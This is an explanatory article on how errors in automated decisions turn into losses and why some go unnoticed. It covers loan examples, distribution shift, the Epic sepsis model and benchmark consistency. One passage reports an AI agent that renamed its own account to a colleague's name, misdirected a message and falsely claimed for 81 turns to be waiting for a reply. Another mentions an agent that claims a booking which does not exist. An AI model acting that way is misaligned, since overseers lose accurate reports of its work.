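# Decision risk in intelligent systems: how errors in automated decisions spread and are detected

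## What is decision risk, and how is it calculated?

Decision risk is the expected loss when a machine's decisions take effect and some of them are wrong. Banks let software approve loans and block card payments. Hospitals use it to choose which scans a doctor should read first, and companies increasingly let AI programs handle whole tasks, such as refunds, on their own. All of these systems make mistakes, and the resulting loss depends partly on how often they do, and partly on things that have little to do with the software, such as whether anyone checks a decision before it takes effect.

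Decision risk therefore depends on both the system and its use, as *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) points out. A credit-scoring model is equally accurate whether it picks who receives an advertising leaflet or who gets a mortgage, but only the mortgage decision can deprive someone of a house.

A hypothetical online lender uses software to approve or refuse 10,000 loan applications a day. Each approval or refusal is an automated decision because the lender pays out or turns the applicant away accordingly, unless someone steps in first.

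### Faults, errors and failures

The distinction between faults, errors and failures comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service users receive departs from the correct service. An error is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. Suppose the lender's software misreads any salary that an applicant gives per week. The fault has no effect until such an applicant applies. The software then calculates the wrong income, which is an error. If the error changes the decision, the lender refuses someone it should have accepted, which is a failure. Often the decision won't change, because the applicant may earn enough to qualify even on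 the wrong figure.

Other engineers use the same words differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international software standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, nearly the reverse of the order used here, and warns that the meanings vary from one standard to the next. From here on, an *error* is a single wrong decision, or a wrong step inside a longer task, and a *fault* is whatever caused it. A *failure* occurs when one or more errors keep the system from delivering what its operator intended. *Harm* is the damage that follows when a person or another system acts on an error. *Loss* is the size of that damage, usually in dollars, and *risk* is the average loss per decision over the cases the system meets.

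People often learn only later whether a decision was right. For an approved loan, the *true outcome* (which researchers call the "label") is whether the borrower repaid. Many systems also attach a confidence to each decision. That confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the decisions are right, so that 90% of decisions made with 90% confidence turn out right. Calibration describes decisions as a group, so a confidence of 90% doesn't show which 10% are wrong.

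An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that feeds the model information, calls its tools and tracks progress. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps recorded.

Wang and colleagues trace one run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming and the misdirected message are errors. The failure is that the server was never started. The harm is small: an account in a shared system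 kept the wrong name, and restarting the agent would not have corrected it.

An agent's own account of a run can't establish whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### From an error to a loss

Most errors never cost anything, because somebody catches them or because they don't matter. A useful calculation has to separate how often a system errs from how often an error gets through, and both of those from what it costs when it does. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

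E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P stands for probability, E for an average, and the vertical bar for "given". P(F) is the chance that a decision is wrong. F is for failure, Srivastava and Sah's term for what is called an error above. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a wrong decision ends in harm when the degree of automation is A, on a scale from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs.

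The derivation takes a few lines. Sort all decisions into those that end in harm and those that don't. The harmless ones cost nothing, so the average loss over all decisions is the average loss among the harmful ones multiplied by their share, P(H). Harm can come from wrong decisions or from right ones, so

P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | not F, A) × P(not F | A)

If right decisions never do harm, the second half drops out. If the error rate is also the same at every degree of automation, P(F | A) becomes P(F), which leaves the formula.

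Srivastava and Sah show that the middle factor equals the chance that a wrong decision is carried out, provided that only errors that are carried out do harm and that every such error does some harm. This makes the factor easier to measure, because an operator can count the errors that were carried out but often cannot see the harm. The assumption that every such error does harm is plainly too strong, but it is not needed if the last factor is the average loss over all errors that are carried out, including those that cause no loss.

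The formula for a bank's expected loss on its loans is similar. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gives it in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) as the chance that a borrower defaults, times the amount outstanding, times the share of it that the bank won't recover.

### The lender's bill

In a hypothetical example, the lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers and automatic checks catch three quarters of the errors, so 50 get through. Each uncaught error costs $500 on average, so the lender loses $25,000 a day, or $2.50 per decision.

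Then the error rate climbs to 5%, perhaps because the applicants no longer resemble the ones in the tests (a distribution shift). Now 500 decisions a day are wrong, 125 get through, and the daily loss is $62,500, which is $37,500 more than before. If nobody notices for 30 days, the extra cost is $1.125 million.

| Situation | Wrong per day | Getting through | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 200 | 50 | $25,000 |
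| Error rate rises to 5% | 500 | 125 | $62,500 |
| Error rate falls to 1% | 100 | 25 | $12,500 |
| Checks miss an eighth of errors, not a quarter | 200 | 25 | $12,500 |
| Error rate 5%, and checks can stop only 150 errors a day | 500 | 350 | $175,000 |

Because the formula is a product, halving the error rate saves as much as halving the share of errors that slip through, though one may cost more to achieve than the other. Srivastava and Sah work out how to split a budget between the two so that the next dollar spent on either would reduce the loss by the same amount. The value of improving one also depends on the level of the other. When checks stop three quarters of errors, preventing one more wrong decision saves the lender $125 on average, compared with $500 if there were no checks.

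The formula gives a cost per decision but has no separate term for time, and the lender pays that cost on every decision until somebody steps in. Spotting the jump to 5% after three days instead of 30 would cut the extra loss from $1.125 million to $112,500, even with the same software and checks. So the lender can reduce its losses by making fewer errors, catching more of them, or noticing sooner when the error rate or the checks get worse. Srivastava and Sah include detection speed in A, which they set to the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has (a person decides, a person approves, or the system decides), how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone detects a problem. Because A takes the highest score, a system that is easy to override still counts as highly automated if problems take a long time to detect.

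The bottom row of the table can mislead because it assumes that reviewers have enough spare capacity to keep catching three quarters of errors when the number of errors more than doubles. If they were already at capacity with 150 errors a day, all 300 extra errors would get through, and the extra loss would be $150,000 a day, four times the earlier figure.

Srivastava and Sah give a credit example with 1,000 applications a month, a 3% error rate and a $50,000 loss from each harmful error. Near-full automation lets 85% of errors through and costs $1.275 million a month, while human review lets 15% through and costs $225,000. The 82% saving follows entirely from these two assumed percentages. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their paper is theoretical and leave measurement to later work.

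### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that error rates don't depend on automation is reasonable when one team builds and tests a model and another decides how to deploy it. It is less reasonable when the two decisions influence each other, because more automation can then lower or raise the error rate. Suppose the lender cuts back its reviewers, so that 85% of errors get through instead of 25%. If the error rate stays at 2%, the formula gives a loss of $85,000 a day. But the lender might test the software harder before relying on it more, which could lower the error rate to 1.5% and the loss to $63,750. Or the faster service might attract many unusual applications, which could raise the error rate to 3% and the loss to $127,500. Srivastava and Sah identify both effects. They also suspect that high automation discouraged careful testing at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440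 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

Nine months later, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) dropped the assumption by making every factor conditional on the system as configured, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. The formula then holds by the ordinary rules of probability. As a result, an operator can no longer carry an error rate over from one configuration to another. If the operator removes the reviewers, the old 2% is only a guess until somebody measures the rate again.

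The other assumption, that harm needs an error, is wrong in a more basic way. Khlaaf objects that safety engineers have always had to worry about systems that do exactly what their specification requires. A self-driving car can move into the correct lane for its turn, as required, and force another driver to brake hard. Similarly, the lender's software might correctly identify people who will repay an expensive loan, some of whom will manage it only by falling behind on the rent. The lender would count all of those decisions as right. Misuse can also cause harm without an error, as when an employee uses the credit system to look up a former partner's debts.

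Srivastava calculates the expected losses from intended behaviour and from misuse separately. For intended behaviour, the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average loss, with no error rate involved. For misuse, it is the probability that someone tries, times the probability that they succeed against the controls, times the average loss. The probability that someone tries is hard to estimate because it changes as people learn what the system can do. The error-rate formula covers only the loss from errors, so an operator who treats it as the whole risk is assuming that these other losses are zero.

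Srivastava also asks for the loss above a stated baseline. If clerks used to get 3% of applications wrong, with the same checks and the same cost per error, the lender's software has reduced the loss, even though its errors still cost $25,000 a day.

### The same average, a different worst case

The lender's $500 loss per error is also an average, and individual errors can differ widely from it. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors that get past the checks are wrong refusals, each costing $100 in lost interest, and 10 are wrong approvals, each costing $2,100 in unpaid debt. The total loss is $25,000. If all 50 were wrong approvals, the loss would be $105,000, even though the error rate would still be 2% and the checks would work just as well.

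Real losses vary far more than that. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists 31 public loss events as a guide to severity. A chatbot's wrong answer about fares cost Air Canada $812, the smallest loss on the list, while a malware outage at FedEx's TNT business cost $300 million. With a range this wide, the average loss depends almost entirely on how often the largest losses occur, which can't be determined from a list of events.

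A second invented company uses software that makes no small errors, but each day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that costs $25 million. Its expected loss is $25,000 a day, the same as the lender's. If the lender's errors are independent of one another and cost exactly $500 each, its losses will fall between about $18,000 and $32,000 on 19 days out of 20, and its total for the year will be very close to $9.1 million. The second company will most likely lose nothing all year, but it has about a 31% chance of making at least one $25 million mistake, which a firm with $20 million in reserve would not survive.

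The dangerous company would also look better in a trial. In a 90-day test, it has a 91% chance of showing no loss. Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without an event to conclude with 95% confidence that the event is rarer than one in 1,000. At one trial a day, that would take more than eight years.

Banks divide losses into expected and unexpected ones. In the Basel Committee's scheme, a bank treats expected losses as a cost of doing business and covers them through its prices and provisions. It holds capital for unexpected losses, the occasional peaks far above the average. The rules that the Bank for International Settlements publishes in 2026 keep this division.

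The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, without specifying how to combine them. Multiplying them, the obvious choice, can make an extreme harm count as minimal risk if it is improbable enough, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They read the Act as putting severity first, since it bans some practices however improbable the harm. They also note that the result depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The second company's chance of disaster is 0.1% per day but 31% per year, so a firm that assesses its own system has an incentive to use the daily figure.

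Srivastava proposes reporting other figures beside the average. One is a tail measure, the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, which requires a reliable estimate of how losses are distributed. Where there is none, Srivastava proposes a stressed loss, for which the operator describes a severe but plausible event, lists the assumptions, and works out whether the organisation could withstand it, without having to assign the event a probability. Nobody has yet tested whether reporting these figures leads to better decisions.

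The lender's daily losses are steady only if its errors are independent. If the software were instead perfect on 49 days out of 50, and a corrupted data feed made all 10,000 decisions wrong on the fiftieth, the error rate would still be 2%. If the checks still stopped three quarters of the errors and each remaining error still cost $500, every factor in the formula would be unchanged, and so would the average loss. But the whole loss, $1.25 million, would come in one day. The Basel Committee makes the same point about loans, noting that the individual misfortunes of many small borrowers tend to cancel out, while the effects of a recession do not.

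With AI, the shared cause can reach beyond a single firm because many companies build on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that one model's failure could cause thousands of simultaneous losses among otherwise unrelated policyholders. Insurers seem to fear this more than a single large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further upstream.

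## Why does a system that passed its tests go wrong in use?

A test measures how often a system errs on one set of cases. Developers usually gather cases whose true outcomes they know, set some aside at random, train the system on the rest, and count its errors on the held-out cases. Because the draw is random, the held-out cases resemble the training cases, but next year's cases may not. The count also depends on the quality of the recorded outcomes, which may not be the ones that matter to the people who rely on the system.

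Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how much tests on randomly drawn cases can overstate a system's reliability. They compared 12 ways of predicting engineering quantities such as the strength of concrete, each of which gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On randomly drawn test cases, the methods that set their ranges from errors on held-out data captured the true value at least 94.6% of the time on all seven datasets. On cases outside the training conditions, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data or an air-quality sensor moving from autumn into winter, the average success rate among the 11 methods that always give a range fell to between 40% and 75%, and none was reliably better than the others. Tuning on the old data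 didn't help, because the gains there were almost unrelated to results under the new conditions.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, define a distribution shift as a difference in P(x, y) between training and use. Here x is the information the system receives about a case, y is the true outcome, and P(x, y) is how often each combination occurs. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

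P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A shift between testing and use can change the mix of inputs P(x), the base rate of outcomes P(y), or the relation between inputs and outcomes P(y | x).

### A different mix of inputs

Suppose the lender's software gets 1% of salaried applicants wrong and 11% of self-employed ones, whose incomes are harder to judge. In the tests, one applicant in ten was self-employed, so the total error rate was

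0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 11% = 2%

Then a rival stops lending to the self-employed, and they come to make up 40% of applicants:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 11% = 5%

This jump cost the lender an extra $37,500 a day. The software hasn't changed and is as good with each kind of applicant as before. The 2% was accurate for the mix of applicants in the tests. Researchers call this change in the mix covariate shift.

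Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues applied the same weighted average to image-recognition systems, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of the two kinds of applicant. They estimated the share of unfamiliar inputs while the system ran. In simulations on five datasets, their accuracy estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true figure, and closer than the ordinary held-out figure. The calculation requires an error rate for unfamiliar inputs, which developers can measure only if they have some of those inputs to test on.

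### A different base rate

A medical test catches 80% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 people are ill, it flags 80 of them and 45 of the 900 healthy people, so 64% of its 125 alarms are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 people are ill, the same test flags 16 of them and 49 of the 980 healthy people, so about 25% of its 65 alarms are correct.

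The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 9 before the alarm become 16 to 9 after it, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 16 to 49. A change in the base rate alone, which researchers call label shift, therefore also changes P(y | x), but an operator who knows the new rate can calculate the effect and correct for it, for instance by raising the score at which the alarm goes off.

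The overall error rate can hide the problem, because here it falls as the alarms become less reliable. In the first population the test gives 65 wrong results per 1,000 people (20 missed cases and 45 false alarms), and in the second it gives 53 (4 and 49). An operator who looked only at the error rate would conclude that the test had improved, while the staff who answer the alarms would find that three out of four were false.

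### A different relation between inputs and outcomes

In a recession, an applicant with the same salary, debts and employer as one from last year may be much less likely to repay, so the right decision on an identical application may be different.

In the lender's earlier figures, a wrong refusal cost $100 in lost interest and a wrong approval cost $2,100 in unpaid debt. Approving an applicant is therefore profitable on average if the chance of default is below 100 / 2,200, or about 4.5%. If 1,000 applicants a day each have a 4% chance of default, approving them all earns 960 × $100 and loses 40 × $2,100, for an expected profit of $12,000. If the recession raises their chance of default to 12%, approving them loses $164,000.

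A recession also raises the base rate of default, but correcting for the new base rate wouldn't be enough. That correction works only if people who default still resemble past defaulters. If hotel workers with spotless records start to default, the software's ranking of applicants is itself wrong. The lender can't see this in the applications, which may look the same as ever, and has to wait for borrowers to miss payments, which can take months.

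### Why some shifts do no harm

A shift is harmful only if it raises risk beyond the operator's tolerance, and many shifts don't. The lender's error rate is 1% plus a tenth of the self-employed share, so a lender that tolerates 3% can let that share double to 20%. If the share falls, so does the error rate. A wave of applicants from a new city would be obvious in the data but wouldn't change the error rate if the software handled them as well as everyone else. Even a change in the relation between applicants' data and default can be harmless. If a recession raises the chance of default mainly among people the lender was already refusing, no decision needs to change, and more of the refusals turn out to be right.

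A steady average can also hide a harmful change. Suppose the self-employed share falls to 5% while the error rate on self-employed applicants rises to 21%. The overall error rate is still 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%, although a self-employed applicant is now nearly twice as likely to get a wrong answer.

### Splitting a drop between the two causes

If the error rate rises, the operator needs to know whether the mix of inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A change in the mix leaves the old data valid, and the operator needs more cases of the kind that has become common. If the relation has changed, the old data are misleading and only new outcomes will help.

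Suppose the lender's error rate has risen from 2% to 7% while the self-employed share has risen from 10% to 40%. The lender reweights the old held-out set to match the new mix, giving each self-employed case a weight of 4 (0.40 / 0.10) and each salaried case a weight of 2/3 (0.60 / 0.90). The error rate on the reweighted set is 5%, which is the rate to expect if only the mix had changed. The new mix therefore accounts for three of the five extra points, and the other two must come from a changed relation.

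However, the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the new outcomes show that the error rate is still 1% for salaried applicants but has risen from 11% to 16% for the self-employed. If the lender first applies these new rates to the old mix, it gets 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 16% = 2.5%. By this calculation, the changed relation explains only half a point and the mix explains four and a half. Both calculations are correct. The five extra points of error on self-employed applicants raise the overall error rate more when those applicants make up a larger share, and the analyst has to assign that joint effect to one cause or the other.

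Real cases don't fall neatly into two groups, so researchers estimate a weight for each case: how common such a case is now, divided by how common it was in the old data. This fails if the new cases have no counterpart among the old ones. Lawal and colleagues included one method that relied on such weights, and it gave no answer for 98% of cases on the datasets that went beyond the training range. They also point out that the method can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, since the weights depend only on the inputs.

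### Shortcuts and stand-in targets

Sometimes a fault is present from the start, and a shift in the data exposes it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to associate the disease with the watermarks of particular hospitals. A model for skin cancer relied mainly on markings on the skin that were unrelated to the diagnosis. Such shortcuts work on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so tests on those cases don't reveal them. Testing the pneumonia model on X-rays from other hospitals could have exposed the fault.

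Other systems go wrong without any shift, because their developers trained and tested them on a target that only stands in for the real one. Obermeyer and colleagues found a well-known case, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems used a commercial algorithm, which affected millions of people, to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

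The algorithm may have predicted costs very well, in which case it would have passed a test on held-out cost records, and more cost data would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of extra help going to Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

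The people who label training data may also answer a slightly different question from the one the system will have to decide. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment in which researchers built two versions of several rule-checking models, including one that judged from photographs whether an outfit broke an office dress code. For one version of this model, people described each picture, noting for example that it showed a short skirt, and the researchers then marked it as a violation. For the other, people read the dress code and judged whether the outfit broke it. The models trained on descriptions gave harsher verdicts.

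When people judged comments from an online forum, they were more likely to say that a comment was negative about race or religion than to say that it broke the forum's rule against such comments. The likely reason is that people are more lenient when they know they are passing judgment on someone. If a company saved money by training its model on old labels that only described comments, the model could score very well when tested against more of the same labels and still punish people whom the company's own staff would have let off.

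### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems affected a model that predicts sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

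Most studies of the model report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at an alert threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Most important for patients, it identified only 183 people with sepsis (7%) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. For the others with sepsis, it either missed the illness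 or added little to what doctors were already doing.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap between the two figures in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed on what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to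 find one case.

A second Michigan team asked how much of the model's remaining skill came from the doctors. Its AUROC was 0.62 on scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.53 when the researchers kept only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection, and the order goes into the record that the model reads. A score that rises after the order counts as a successful prediction in a test, but gives the doctor no new information. An Epic spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in working hospitals and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. A model with mediocre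 predictions might still help if it makes staff more attentive, but that wouldn't make the AUROC that Epic reported accurate.

The problem wasn't confined to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest results came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, and the two highest from hospitals with 4% to 5%. A higher sepsis rate doesn't change the AUROC on its own, so the likelier explanation is that the two lowest-scoring hospitals treat sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out.

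Patel and colleagues also found uneven results for Epic's other models. A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. One for predicting missed appointments scored 0.62 against Epic's 0.77, and one for end-of-life care scored 0.76 against 0.89. Part of the end-of-life gap seems to come from a different mix of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients and got 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered people aged 65 or older and got 0.82. All of these comparisons are between Epic's tests and results from other hospitals, so they don't show that any of the models got worse over time.

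### What the second version fixed

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital system tunes on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with what Epic had reported, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site and every threshold.

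Most alerts were still wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Two sites show the base-rate effect clearly. The model wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis at Oregon Health & Science University and only 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet 26% of alerts were right in Oregon and 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. If MetroHealth had Oregon's rate of sepsis and nothing else changed, about half of its alerts would be right. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could get very different results.

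One weakness of that study is that staff could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have contributed to some of the cases counted as correct predictions. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

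In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.94 with a definition derived from Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with the clinical definition used in training, and 0.85 with the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally. The researchers also computed the figures weekly for five and a half months and found no decline.

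The mix of patients also affects the AUROC in this study. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the clinical definition, the AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The 0.63 that Michigan reported in 2021 came from admitted patients only, so comparing it with the 0.89 overstates the second version's improvement. The fair comparison is the one at the four health systems, where both versions ran on the same patients.

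| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | not given | not given |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, clinical definition | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

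The two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether the second version still depends on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another common step when doctors suspect sepsis, and the AUROC under the clinical definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a fall of at most 0.02. They moved the onset time forward to the first lactate order instead of discarding scores, and this difference in method may explain some of the gap.

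The clinical definition of sepsis is itself a stand-in for the moment when a patient needs treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres reviewed descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis began according to the definition. At two of the four health systems in the 2026 comparison, the median correct alert came less than five hours before onset. Those alerts would count as early warnings in a test, but the surveyed clinicians would, on average, already have started treatment.

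### Language models and consistency

The developer of a general-purpose language model can't hold out a sample of next year's cases, because users can ask it anything. Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the choice of questions affects the result in the same way as the lender's mix of applicants. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this point about easy and hard questions. Suppose two models both get 99% of easy questions right, but one gets 60% of hard questions right and the other 80%. On a benchmark with 5% hard questions, they score nearly the same, 97% and 98%. For a user who asks hard questions half the time, the figures are about 80% and 90%. The paper found that such mismatches are common across benchmarks, as are cases where a model improves on questions of a difficulty that the benchmark doesn't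 include and its score barely changes.

A benchmark score also usually comes from asking each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how often models get a question right every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

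The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries at each group of question variants, all five could solve every group. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every try and every variant, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some gap is unavoidable for any imperfect system. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The consistent figure is the relevant one for an automated process that runs unattended.

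Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in May or June 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary requests. The pattern of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months.

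Real users also phrase questions differently, which changes the answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several reworded versions of well-known benchmark questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the median model scored 93.8% with the original wording. Of the questions it got right, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording, and for the worst model that figure was 82%. The median model also solved 64% of the problems it had originally failed when they were reworded. So the original wording didn't systematically favour the models, and 93.8% may be a reasonable average. But a user can't tell from that score which questions will go wrong, because for about one problem in five the answer depended on the wording.

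## Why do many wrong decisions give no sign?

When software crashes, somebody usually notices, but a wrong loan decision looks just like a right one because either way the applicant gets a letter and the system closes the case. A *silent failure* is one that produces no alarm, crash or other visible sign when it happens. To notice one, the operator needs evidence beyond the decision itself. The true outcome would be the best evidence, but it may come late or never. The system's confidence is available at once, but it can be high even when the decision is wrong. The operator can also ask for the system's reasons, though experiments suggest that they do little to help people spot errors.

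### Outcomes that nobody observes

If the lender approves someone who doesn't repay, the missed payments eventually show up in its accounts. Suppose this takes 90 days. If the jump to a 5% error rate adds $37,500 a day in losses, a lender that relied on repayment records alone would lose almost $3.4 million before the records showed a problem.

If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, its records never show the mistake. Of the 50 daily errors that get past the checks in the earlier breakdown, 40 were wrong refusals. The lender can eventually count the 10 wrong approvals, but it has no record of the other 40 errors or the $4,000 a day in interest it would have earned from those applicants.

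Many wrong decisions go unnoticed because the decision itself determines which outcomes people can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if the judge releases that person. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting recovery from neurological illness, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed.

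A held-out set of past loans doesn't solve the problem, since it contains only people who got a loan. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) that measuring accuracy only from observed outcomes may give the wrong result.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company wanted to know whether software would do better. When the software would have refused a loan the officers had approved, the company could tell from the repayment records which decision was right, but it had no such records for loans the officers had refused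 and the software would have approved.

Suppose the lender in the running example used to rely on officers, and compares their decisions on 1,000 past applicants with what its software would have done:

| Applicants | Officers | Software | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | approved | would approve | 12 |
| 50 | approved | would refuse | 9 |
| 100 | refused | would approve | unknown |
| 200 | refused | would refuse | unknown |

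The recorded outcomes leave out the 100 people whom only the software would have approved. On those outcomes, the software looks much better than the officers. Of the 650 recorded loans it would have approved, 12 defaulted (1.8%), compared with 21 of the 700 the officers approved (3%).

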